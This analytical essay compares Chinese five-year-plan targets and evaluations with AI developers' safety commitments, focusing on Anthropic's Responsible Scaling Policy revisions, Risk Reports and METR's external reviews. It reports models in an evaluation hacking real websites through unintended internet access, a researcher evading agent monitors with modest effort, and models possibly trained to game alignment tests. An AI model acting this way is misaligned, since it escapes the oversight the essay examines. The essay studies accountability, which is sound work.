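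OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to publish an equivalent of the Roadmap. Their teams presumably have projects and deadlines, but outsiders cannot trace a promise in the safety framework to the people working on it. Williams and Freund hope that other developers will adopt Roadmaps. The companies may hesitate, because Anthropic's log of delayed and retired goals makes the company look less reliable than a competitor that publishes no goals. Anthropic deserves some credit for keeping the log when the three are compared.

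A developer could also copy the check that the NDRC's four reviewers made. Somebody outside the teams that do the work would list every promise in the safety framework, with a dated goal and the name of the person responsible for each. Any promise without these would need an explanation. This might take one employee a day or two each quarter. On 19 October, the check would have revealed that the moonshot promise is still in the RSP but no longer has a dated goal of its own. It would not have revealed the February change to the security standard, because the list only covers promises that the leadership has left in the framework.

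## Binding and non-binding targets

A single list of every promise in a safety framework would not show that a safeguard against biological weapons matters more than an experimental security project. Chinese planners divide their targets into two classes, binding and predictive. Government bodies must meet binding targets, and officials who miss one can receive worse evaluations. A predictive target (also translated as "anticipatory") is a result that the planners expect or want, without the same obligation to achieve it.

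The eleventh plan was the first to include binding targets of this kind. Besides the 20% cut in energy use per unit of GDP, the government bound itself to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 10%, lose no more than two million hectares of farmland and bring another 49 million people into the basic pension system. The targets of 7.5% annual economic growth and 45 million new urban jobs were only predictive.

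According to Heilmann and Melton, planners regard the binding targets as promises from the government to society, and the targets bind governments at every level rather than firms. This fits the eleventh and twelfth plans, in which every target for growth, income and employment is predictive, while most of the binding ones concern natural resources, pollution or public services. Local officials hardly needed a binding target for growth, since the Party's evaluations already favoured growth.

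Heilmann and Melton list 8 binding targets out of 22 in the eleventh five-year plan and 16 out of 27 in the twelfth. Naughton also cites 8 and 16, but the twelfth plan is sometimes said to have 13, probably because its separate cuts for four pollutants are counted as one target. Counting this way lowers the eleventh plan's total from 8 to 7, because that plan covered two of the four pollutants. The number of binding targets therefore doubled or nearly doubled in five years, depending on the method.

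### Binding on whom?

Naughton questions the word "binding", asking of the plan's binding target for population growth, "binding, but upon whom?" In practice the central government divides such a target among local officials, warns them of sanctions and leaves them to find their own methods. He contrasts this with the twelfth plan's promise of 36 million units of affordable housing. A government with money and land can build housing itself, but to meet an energy target it has to make other people change what they do.

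He also describes a trade-off that affects any organisation that rewards people for hitting a number. An indicator should be easy to observe and should closely match what the leaders want, but these two qualities tend to conflict. Once a reward depends on the indicator, people will put some of their effort into improving the score in ways that don't advance the real aim.

The energy target was binding. It was easy to observe, and planners could divide it down to a single factory. But the eleventh plan's larger aim was to move China away from heavy industry and towards services and knowledge-intensive work, and that largely failed. The plan had a target much closer to this aim, to raise the service sector's share of the economy by three percentage points, but it was only predictive.

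Even energy intensity was harder to observe than it looked. China reported a 19% cut, just short of the target, but after the plan had begun, statisticians raised the figure for energy use in 2005, the baseline year, by 5%. Against the old baseline, the cut would have been about 15% (0.81 × 1.05 ≈ 0.85). That comparison is a little unfair, because the old figure probably left out coal that local governments had hidden, and Naughton doesn't think anyone faked the result. But the revision made the target much easier to meet. Naughton also notes that energy intensity had fallen about as fast in earlier five-year periods, except from 2000 to 2005, so some of the improvement may have been a return to the trend.

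A binding target works only if the people who have to meet it have the capacity and an incentive to do so, and if progress is measured with data that others can see and check. There also can't be too many such targets, because an official with sixteen top priorities will have to choose among them. Naughton accepts a few compulsory targets, and thinks California's requirement that utilities buy renewable power works reasonably well, but he warns against setting too many. China's energy campaign was weakest on data but did well on incentives and capacity, because several agencies and substantial subsidies supported it.

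### Three kinds of AI commitment

AI developers make three main kinds of safety commitment: conditional requirements, dated project goals and reporting duties.

A conditional requirement comes into force when a model passes a capability threshold. In version 3.0 of its RSP, for example, Anthropic promised that once its models could automate the work of top research teams, it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. For the same threshold, it recommended that the whole industry be able to stop even top-tier states from stealing model weights. The logs are like the affordable housing target because Anthropic can produce them by its own efforts, whereas a company's ability to keep out a foreign intelligence service depends partly on that service's capabilities.

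Some conditional requirements also depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it promises to match their safety or wait until it can. If just one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for these strong promises hold, and outsiders will usually know even less.

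Project goals with target dates, such as those in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, most closely match China's predictive targets. The company expects to meet these goals but isn't obliged to.

Reporting duties are the easiest to check because they have deadlines. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides that a model used only inside the company poses significant extra risk, it must publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. But meeting these deadlines doesn't make a model safer. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could publish a Risk Report calling the risk unacceptably high, justify deployment anyway, and provoke much less reaction than a pause would have.

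### How Anthropic softened its requirements

Before February 2026, the RSP relied mainly on conditional requirements, backed by the commitment to pause. Version 3.0 replaced part of this approach with Roadmap goals. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and grades its own progress on them.

One reason was competition from less careful developers. The other was the distortion Karnofsky saw in the old risk assessments, when a bad finding could force a pause. This distortion resembles Naughton's trade-off, because a binding requirement can distort the measurement that triggers it. Publicly graded goals reduce the problem, but only because a bad finding has milder consequences for the company.

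The old requirements were also less binding than many readers believed. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version went further and let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic had also never clearly defined the safeguards for the higher levels. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were always conditional in principle, and that version 3 changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could relax if others didn't match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it strengthens if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

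Turning an undefined requirement into a goal makes sense, because staff can't comply with it and outsiders can't check it. But Anthropic could have made more of its smaller promises binding at the same time. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before the company deploys a model above a certain capability level. A staffing minimum is only a loose proxy for the real aim, since a fully staffed team can still work on the wrong thing, but it is simple to check and entirely within the company's power to meet.

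### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure, perplexity, that might do for AI what energy intensity did for China's planners. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. At each point in a passage, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

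Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own results, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

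Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman back perplexity as the measure, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. It would be fair to ask them Naughton's question.

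Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, when it has learned to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, when developers train it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. If developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

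Reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on pretraining would at best slow progress by about half. It might do less, since companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

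Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to decide whether an unusual tokeniser or a different training objective counts as cheating. Companies might also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once somebody lifted or broke it.

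Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. That is a fair criticism of the RSP, which calls for developers to give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. Such an argument fits the real aim closely because it is about the harm itself, but two honest readers can disagree about whether it succeeds. They would have much less room to disagree about a perplexity score if they had agreed on the test.

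Perplexity may be better used to decide when a company must assess its models. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP, from October 2024, used similar triggers. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from later training, so that progress outside pretraining couldn't go unreviewed indefinitely. A modern version could require an assessment whenever loss fell by a fixed amount or a few months had passed, whichever came first. A company that gamed the score could then delay an assessment by a few months at most.

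### Sorting five commitments

A commitment is a good candidate for the binding list if the company can keep it on its own, someone outside the responsible team can check it, and a breach could do harm that later work wouldn't repair. The company may change an adjustable commitment before the planning period ends, as long as it does so openly. The sorting below is an inference from Chinese practice. The first two commitments come from the RSP. The third is Anthropic's new waiting period, which *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported in December. The fourth resembles several Roadmap goals.

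| Commitment | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Binding | The company controls it, and outsiders need the reports to check other promises. |
| Keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as today's | Binding | A lapse could be irreversible. |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Binding | The company controls it, and a dangerous model could affect its successors. |
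| Finish a prototype of a new security method by a set date | Adjustable | Research may show that the method doesn't work or that another is better. |
| Train no model below a set perplexity | Adjustable | Nobody yet knows which number corresponds to which danger. |

In its weapons commitment, Anthropic rightly promises to maintain its protections without guaranteeing that they will always succeed, because attackers adapt. The company should be bound to a minimum level of protection, tested regularly against new attacks, but its engineers should be free to replace any classifier with a better one.

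The waiting period is easy to comply with but may not serve its purpose well, because 14 days will pass whether or not anybody examines the model. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and that delay has the same weakness. The company should therefore attach a short list of required tests to the waiting period and treat 14 days as the minimum. It would also have to define "using" a model, since a researcher who asks the new model to fix a bug in the training code on day three has arguably broken the rule.

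The perplexity limit is the target most likely to move from non-binding to binding. That change would be justified if researchers could show that models below a certain score reliably gained a dangerous ability or escaped the available monitoring. Until then, a company could make the review binding and leave the limit adjustable. Each time a model reached the current limit, people outside the training team would have to assess it before training continued, even if they then decided the limit was too low or too high.

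## Evaluation midway through the plan

Sorting commitments into binding and adjustable ones does little good unless somebody later checks whether the company kept them. The NDRC has checked every Chinese plan since the eleventh. Xing and Li explain in *China*, a paper for a 2019 conference on evaluation, that the NDRC evaluates each plan twice. The mid-term evaluation shows leaders roughly how the plan is progressing while they can still adjust it, and the final one summarizes the results for policymakers.

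A mid-term evaluation goes roughly like this:

1. Around the third year, the NDRC starts the evaluation.
2. Ministries and local governments review their own progress and send in their figures.
3. Outside evaluators may add their own assessments, which the central government encourages.
4. The NDRC compares the results with the targets, considers what has changed in China and abroad, and suggests how to carry out the rest of the plan.
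5. It publishes a report, which the government also presents to the standing committee of the National People's Congress.
6. Planners use the findings when they start on the next plan.

Since the thirteenth plan, the NDRC has also monitored progress every year, especially on pollution and poverty. Since 2015, the National Audit Office has conducted quarterly audits of how ministries and regions carry out major policies. In the second quarter of 2019, it audited the environment ministry and the tax administration, among others, and found problems with employment, poverty relief, environmental governance and tax cuts. The audited bodies are then supposed to correct their policies.

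The outside evaluators are the weakest part of the procedure. Xing and Li say that China has too few professional evaluators and lacks independent evaluation organisations. They work at a national evaluation centre, and an independent evaluator might be more sceptical of the example they give of its work. The example is a study for the NDRC of a reform of official cars, which they say "undoubtedly improved" how officials used 100,000 vehicles.

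### Sixteen indicators out of twenty

The fourteenth plan, for 2021 to 2025, had 20 main indicators. According to Xinhua's *Q&A* (2025), the NDRC's evaluation at the end of 2023 found that China had achieved four of them early, was ahead of schedule on five and was on track with seven. Xinhua does not mention the other four, so readers have to do the subtraction to learn that a fifth of the main indicators were presumably behind schedule, the only category left. The article came out in May 2025, with eight months of the plan left, so Xinhua could also have reported how those four were doing by then.

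The count is also flawed because it treats all 20 indicators alike. Xinhua explains the difference between binding and predictive targets earlier in the article but doesn't say how many of each were on track. If all the indicators behind schedule were binding, 16 out of 20 would be a poor result. The four early successes may mean that officials worked hard or that planners set easy targets.

### Figures from the people being judged

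The ministries and local governments under evaluation supply much of the evidence about themselves. Xing and Li report that a growing number of provinces evaluate their departments every year, and that the results directly affect officials' pay and count towards promotion. An official who submits figures that show poor performance may therefore lose pay or a promotion.

The official's superiors have little reason to check the city's figures closely, because those figures go into the province's, and the province's go into the national total. If the total meets the target, officials at every level look competent. At the top, the NDRC evaluates a plan that it drafted.

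The energy figures behind the eleventh plan were wrong because some local governments had hidden their mines' output in response to an earlier government crackdown on small, dangerous coal mines. Official statistics therefore showed a huge fall in coal use up to 2000, followed by a surge. Naughton notes that official sources were still publishing these figures when the plan came out. The 5% correction to the baseline came only after the plan had begun.

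Naughton argues that a target like this leaves plenty of room for misreporting, because local officials can manipulate the figures for both energy use and GDP. Suppose a province saves no energy, but understates its energy use by 3% and overstates its output by 3%. Its reported energy intensity falls by almost 6% (0.97 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 0.94), which is more than a quarter of the way to a 20% target.

An evaluator who repeated a province's calculation using the province's own figures would get the same answer, even if the figures were wrong. To catch the error, the evaluator would need a source the province doesn't control, such as electricity meters or records of coal shipments. AI evaluators have the same problem if they can read only the company's own report.

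### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic evaluates itself much more often than China does, because it must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under Anthropic's policy, each report must describe the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It always covers internal models that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy.

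For each threat, the report sets out the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also state whether the company thinks it has crossed a capability threshold and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's experts write the draft and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision afterwards.

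Even with that procedure, the reports contain some bad news. Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that contractors' conversations with its models had gone unfiltered for eleven months, and it downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The conversations were presumably already going unfiltered when the company wrote its February report, so that evaluation missed the problem.

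In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he was sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it could have kept to itself. However, he doubts that the company would notice a serious problem in time. He points out that in one evaluation its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back over its records.

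A company can be candid in its own evaluation and still be wrong, because it can only disclose what it has noticed. Unlike hiding coal, this fault can't be corrected by more honesty, so someone outside the company has to look for what it missed.

Claude is one of the reviewers Anthropic has tried, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment is of Claude models. Still, Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a worry he shares, that people are likely to manage what they know they will measure. A developer can unintentionally train a model to do well on its alignment tests.

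### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if they prevent readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions meet that standard.

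The first condition is more troubling because the company's own finding triggers the outside review, so a company that underestimates its models will also conclude that nobody needs to review the estimate. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review at any time, which partly addresses this problem. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested one when the August report came out, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

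If a review is compulsory, the rules for it are fairly strict:

- The reviewers must know how evaluations of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may not have family or romantic ties to its staff, or live with any of them. The Trust approves the choice.
- They receive the report within a week of the board and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days.
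- Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must for legal reasons.
- They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

These rules give reviewers almost everything in the report, but not the records behind it. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, which gives them much less access than examining the records themselves would.

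### What METR found

Anthropic has had METR review its reports without waiting for reviews to become compulsory. METR's review of the February report, on the risk that AI would automate research, shows what a careful outsider can find even with limited evidence. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for the models covered, but concluded that Anthropic had not shown that it was.

Part of Anthropic's case came from a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small survey, though it looks like carelessness rather than an attempt to mislead. A more basic objection was that Anthropic's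 argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. So Anthropic was right about the risk, but its evaluation had not shown this. If the next model had been much stronger, the same survey might have given the same reassuring answer.

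METR got a much closer look in the autumn, when Anthropic gave it the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agrees that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered.

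The public and private versions of the August report also differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

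A factor of two matters because doubled progress, plausibly due to automation, is one of the two ways to cross the threshold that makes outside review compulsory. The evidence is far too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question in more depth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate as a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concludes from the assessment and the RSP together that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

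The range is so wide that a reasonable person could put Anthropic on either side of the line. The policy leaves that decision to Anthropic, which gives the company a lot of freedom. It would be safer to make the review compulsory earlier, say as soon as the range of plausible estimates includes two. Under that rule, the August report would have needed an outside review if its public version was heavily redacted, because Anthropic thought a factor above two was plausible.

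### How much the reviewers may see and say

The terms of METR's work changed quickly in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. A reviewer who knows about a veto may still write more cautiously, and readers can't tell whether that happened here.

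On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement, in which a METR team now has access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Сизов (2026) reported in Ukrainian, in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but may still demand redactions in narrow categories that it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

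Access of this kind can provide the second source that a province's energy figures lacked. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. In June, METR (2026) reported two findings that nobody could have learned by reading a Risk Report. The researcher, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would also have access to their notes and planning. The same access to the researcher's notes and planning would have exposed the attempt almost at once.

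The public still sees little of what the reviewers see. In its November assessment, METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, since the assessment was about how to speed up AI research, and the details might help anyone do so. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table helps, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

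Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to turn down the audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

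His last point is the hardest to answer. METR can investigate and publish its findings only as long as Anthropic gives it access. But METR's record on independence is better than he suggests. It told the public in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and in November that the company might have passed a warning threshold. As for staff, the NDRC had only four people reviewing local plans when it got Shanghai to raise its energy target. Six researchers may be enough to compare a list of promises with the company's records, but probably not to repeat all of its safety tests.

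### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR has also assessed Anthropic's competitors, though in less depth. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI that companies use internally. METR had to submit certain earlier evaluations to companies for approval, but none of the four had the right to approve the industry-wide report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants such assessments to become regular across the industry.

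METR also evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Testing at that stage can reveal a dangerous ability while the company can still hold the model back, which is an advantage over Anthropic's reviews. METR's November review came out 83 days after the August Risk Report and 113 days after the date the report covered. By then, the earliest date for Anthropic's next report was nine days away. The findings could improve that report, but they came too late to affect decisions about the models under review. Anthropic says it will try to work towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust review a report.

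A test of one model ends when the company releases that model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have internal bodies that evaluate their models, but neither seems to publish a recurring report on the whole company or to have promised regular outside reviews of such a report. If a safeguard lapsed between two releases, as Anthropic's filters did for its contractors, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company chose to tell them.

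### Risk or promises

China's mid-term evaluation mainly measures whether officials are keeping to the plan, while most evaluations of AI developers measure how dangerous the models are. A company needs both kinds of evaluation. If it tests only for danger, it may pass despite failing safeguards because its models are still too weak to do much harm. Checking only whether it has kept its promises may miss that a new model has made them inadequate.

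| Evaluation | Does it test the models' risk? | Does it test whether the company kept its plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Yes | In part: Anthropic must report missed Roadmap goals and changes to its safeguards |
| METR's reviews of Risk Reports | Yes | Not much: they mainly test Anthropic's evidence and reasoning |
| Anthropic's compliance review by a third party, about once a year | No | Yes, but only whether it followed the main procedures |
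| METR's team inside Anthropic | Yes | The company has promised this |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol before release | Yes | No |

The promise in the fourth row comes from Amodei, who wrote in September that embedded evaluators should "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". METR's published work has so far concentrated on risk. Anthropic also grades itself once a year in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with comments from the Trust. The report's headings are broad aims, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety, so it is of little help in checking whether a particular safeguard was running in a given month.

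The clearest published check on a developer's promises, and one of the oldest, is Anthropic's October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version of the RSP, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The second lapse is more serious, because a model may look safer than it is if testers don't draw out its full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It began tracking gaps in its testing, and it responded to the late evaluations by extending the permitted interval from three months to six. It may have been right that three months led to rushed work, but those who miss a deadline don't usually get to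 extend the next one themselves.

Changing a definition between evaluations causes a similar difficulty. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons between the February and August reports, and disclosed both changes. Mowshowitz considers the new research threshold acceptable but worries that the weapons threshold is now too narrow, since it covers only AI's ability to replace scarce human experts and not other routes to a weapon.

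A developer that changes a definition could report its results under both the old and new definitions for at least one cycle. If China's planners had done so in 2010, they would have published the 15% cut on the old energy baseline beside the official 19%, and readers could have judged the better coal figures for themselves. The same report should list every commitment as met, on track, late or dropped, and the totals should add up to the number of commitments. An outside evaluator with access to the records could then check five or ten commitments marked "met", which would probably take a week or two if the list is in good order.

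## When and how the plan may be revised

If an evaluation finds that a target is out of reach, somebody has to decide whether to try harder or change the target. In China, the planning law adopted in March 2026 now governs that decision. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law codifies proven practice, so much of the procedure probably predates it.

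Officials may not adjust a published plan except through the legal procedure. In the final text, which Wei reproduces, it has five steps:

1. An evaluation during the plan period finds that the plan needs adjusting.
2. The State Council draws up the adjustment.
3. The Party's central leadership agrees to it.
4. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which meets between the annual sessions, examines and approves it.
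5. The authorities publish the adjustment promptly and report it to the next full session of the Congress.

The first draft of the law, from April 2025, did not require a report to the full Congress. According to the legislature's official gazette (2026), some members of the Standing Committee found that draft too general about the legislature's role. The second draft added this requirement.

The law does not specify which targets the government may lower. Changing a binding limit on pollution takes the same five steps as changing a predictive target for growth. In practice, binding targets are harder to change because the central government has already agreed on them with the provinces and tied them to officials' evaluations. During the final debate in March 2026, some deputies asked for more detailed rules on adjustment. The committee in charge of the bill replied that existing laws and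 decisions already covered some of the deputies' suggestions and that officials could work out others in practice.

Smaller changes are easier to make. The law allows officials to adjust national sub-plans when appropriate, under separate rules. The State Council also divides the main five-year indicators into annual targets and balances them from year to year, so one weak year for exports need not require a revision of the Outline.

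This procedure requires the government to evaluate the plan before adjusting it, and to make any adjustment public. It is a much weaker check on the leadership, because the Party centre has to agree before the legislature votes and also wrote the proposal that the Outline follows. Li Hongzhong, who presented the bill to the Congress, said the bill would help turn the Party's positions into the will of the state through legal procedure.

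At the last stage, legislators also changed the rules on publishing the mid-term evaluation. The State Council must answer the Standing Committee's comments in writing, and the public is entitled to see the evaluation, the comments and the reply. The December 2025 draft simply required publication. The adopted text requires it "in an appropriate manner", which gives officials some room to publish less. Oddly, legislators added a phrase about accepting public supervision at the same time.

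### Inherited plans and three crises

China's five-year plans and its governments' terms start in different years. New governments took office in 1998, 2003, 2008 and 2013, while new plans began in 1996, 2001, 2006 and 2011. Each government therefore spent about its first three years carrying out a plan that its predecessor had written.

Heilmann and Melton call the result "lock-in". New leaders could not openly depart from the old targets, and officials' careers depended on meeting them. In return, the leaders had time to secure their position before launching their own policies. Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao took over in 2003, spent three years preparing the eleventh plan and began carrying it out in 2006. In 2026, Li Hongzhong praised the same continuity when he called for following one blueprint to the end, with each leadership continuing the last one's work.

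Lock-in probably matters less now than when Heilmann and Melton described it. Xi has led the Party since 2012, so he has helped shape every plan since the thirteenth and has no predecessor's targets to respect.

AI companies are in a similar position. In 2023 Anthropic wrote requirements for models that did not yet exist, a little like writing a plan for one's successors. But the same chief executive was still in charge when those models arrived, and the company rewrote the requirements. Making a commitment early does not bind a company if the people who made it can still change it once it becomes burdensome.

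Even China has set plan goals aside in emergencies. Heilmann and Melton identify three such periods: 1993 to 1995, when the economy was overheating; 1997 to 1999, around the Asian financial crisis; and 2008 to 2010, around the global one. Each time, the government intervened quickly and later returned to its original goals. A planner they quote said that when a crisis response conflicts with long-term goals, the government sacrifices the goals. Heilmann and Melton consider this flexibility the greatest advantage of the planning system China built after 1993.

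Their own evidence also supports a less flattering view, that Beijing kept returning to the goal of a new growth model partly because it kept failing to reach it. Every plan from the mid-1990s until they wrote in 2013 had made this goal its central task, and they concede that the results were limited. A goal is easy to postpone if everyone knows it will still be there after the crisis. The energy target did better in the third crisis, when Wen kept pressing for it, so an emergency does not have to suspend the whole plan.

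A developer could copy the return to the original goal, as long as it set the date in advance. But it should not do this with its protections against biological weapons, because turning them back on after two months would not undo what somebody learned while they were off.

### Eight revisions of one policy

Anthropic has revised its RSP eight times since September 2023. The changes below come from Anthropic's public log and from Williams and Freund's comparison of versions, but the labels in the last column are inferences.

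| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The longest interval between tests goes from three months to six. | Looser |
| 2.0 | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is passing a threshold without equivalent protection. | Looser |
| 2.0 | The text defines the testing interval and settles whether new test tasks require a change of policy. | Clearer |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold covers help to the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. Anthropic will also reconsider its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards. | Tighter |
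| 2.1 | The threshold for automated research becomes two separate levels, with more detail on safeguards. | Clearer |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard then coming into use no longer covers sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause and turns its strongest security standard into a recommendation for the industry. | Looser |
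| 3.0 | Anthropic must publish Risk Reports and a Roadmap, and some reports need outside review. | Tighter |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The text defines doubled AI progress and confirms that Anthropic remains free to pause. | Clearer |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings. | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A new definition narrows the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. | Probably looser |

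Anthropic released version 3.4 on 8 July, keeping the structure of version 3. The first revision came after almost 13 months, while the four after version 3.0 came less than five weeks apart on average.

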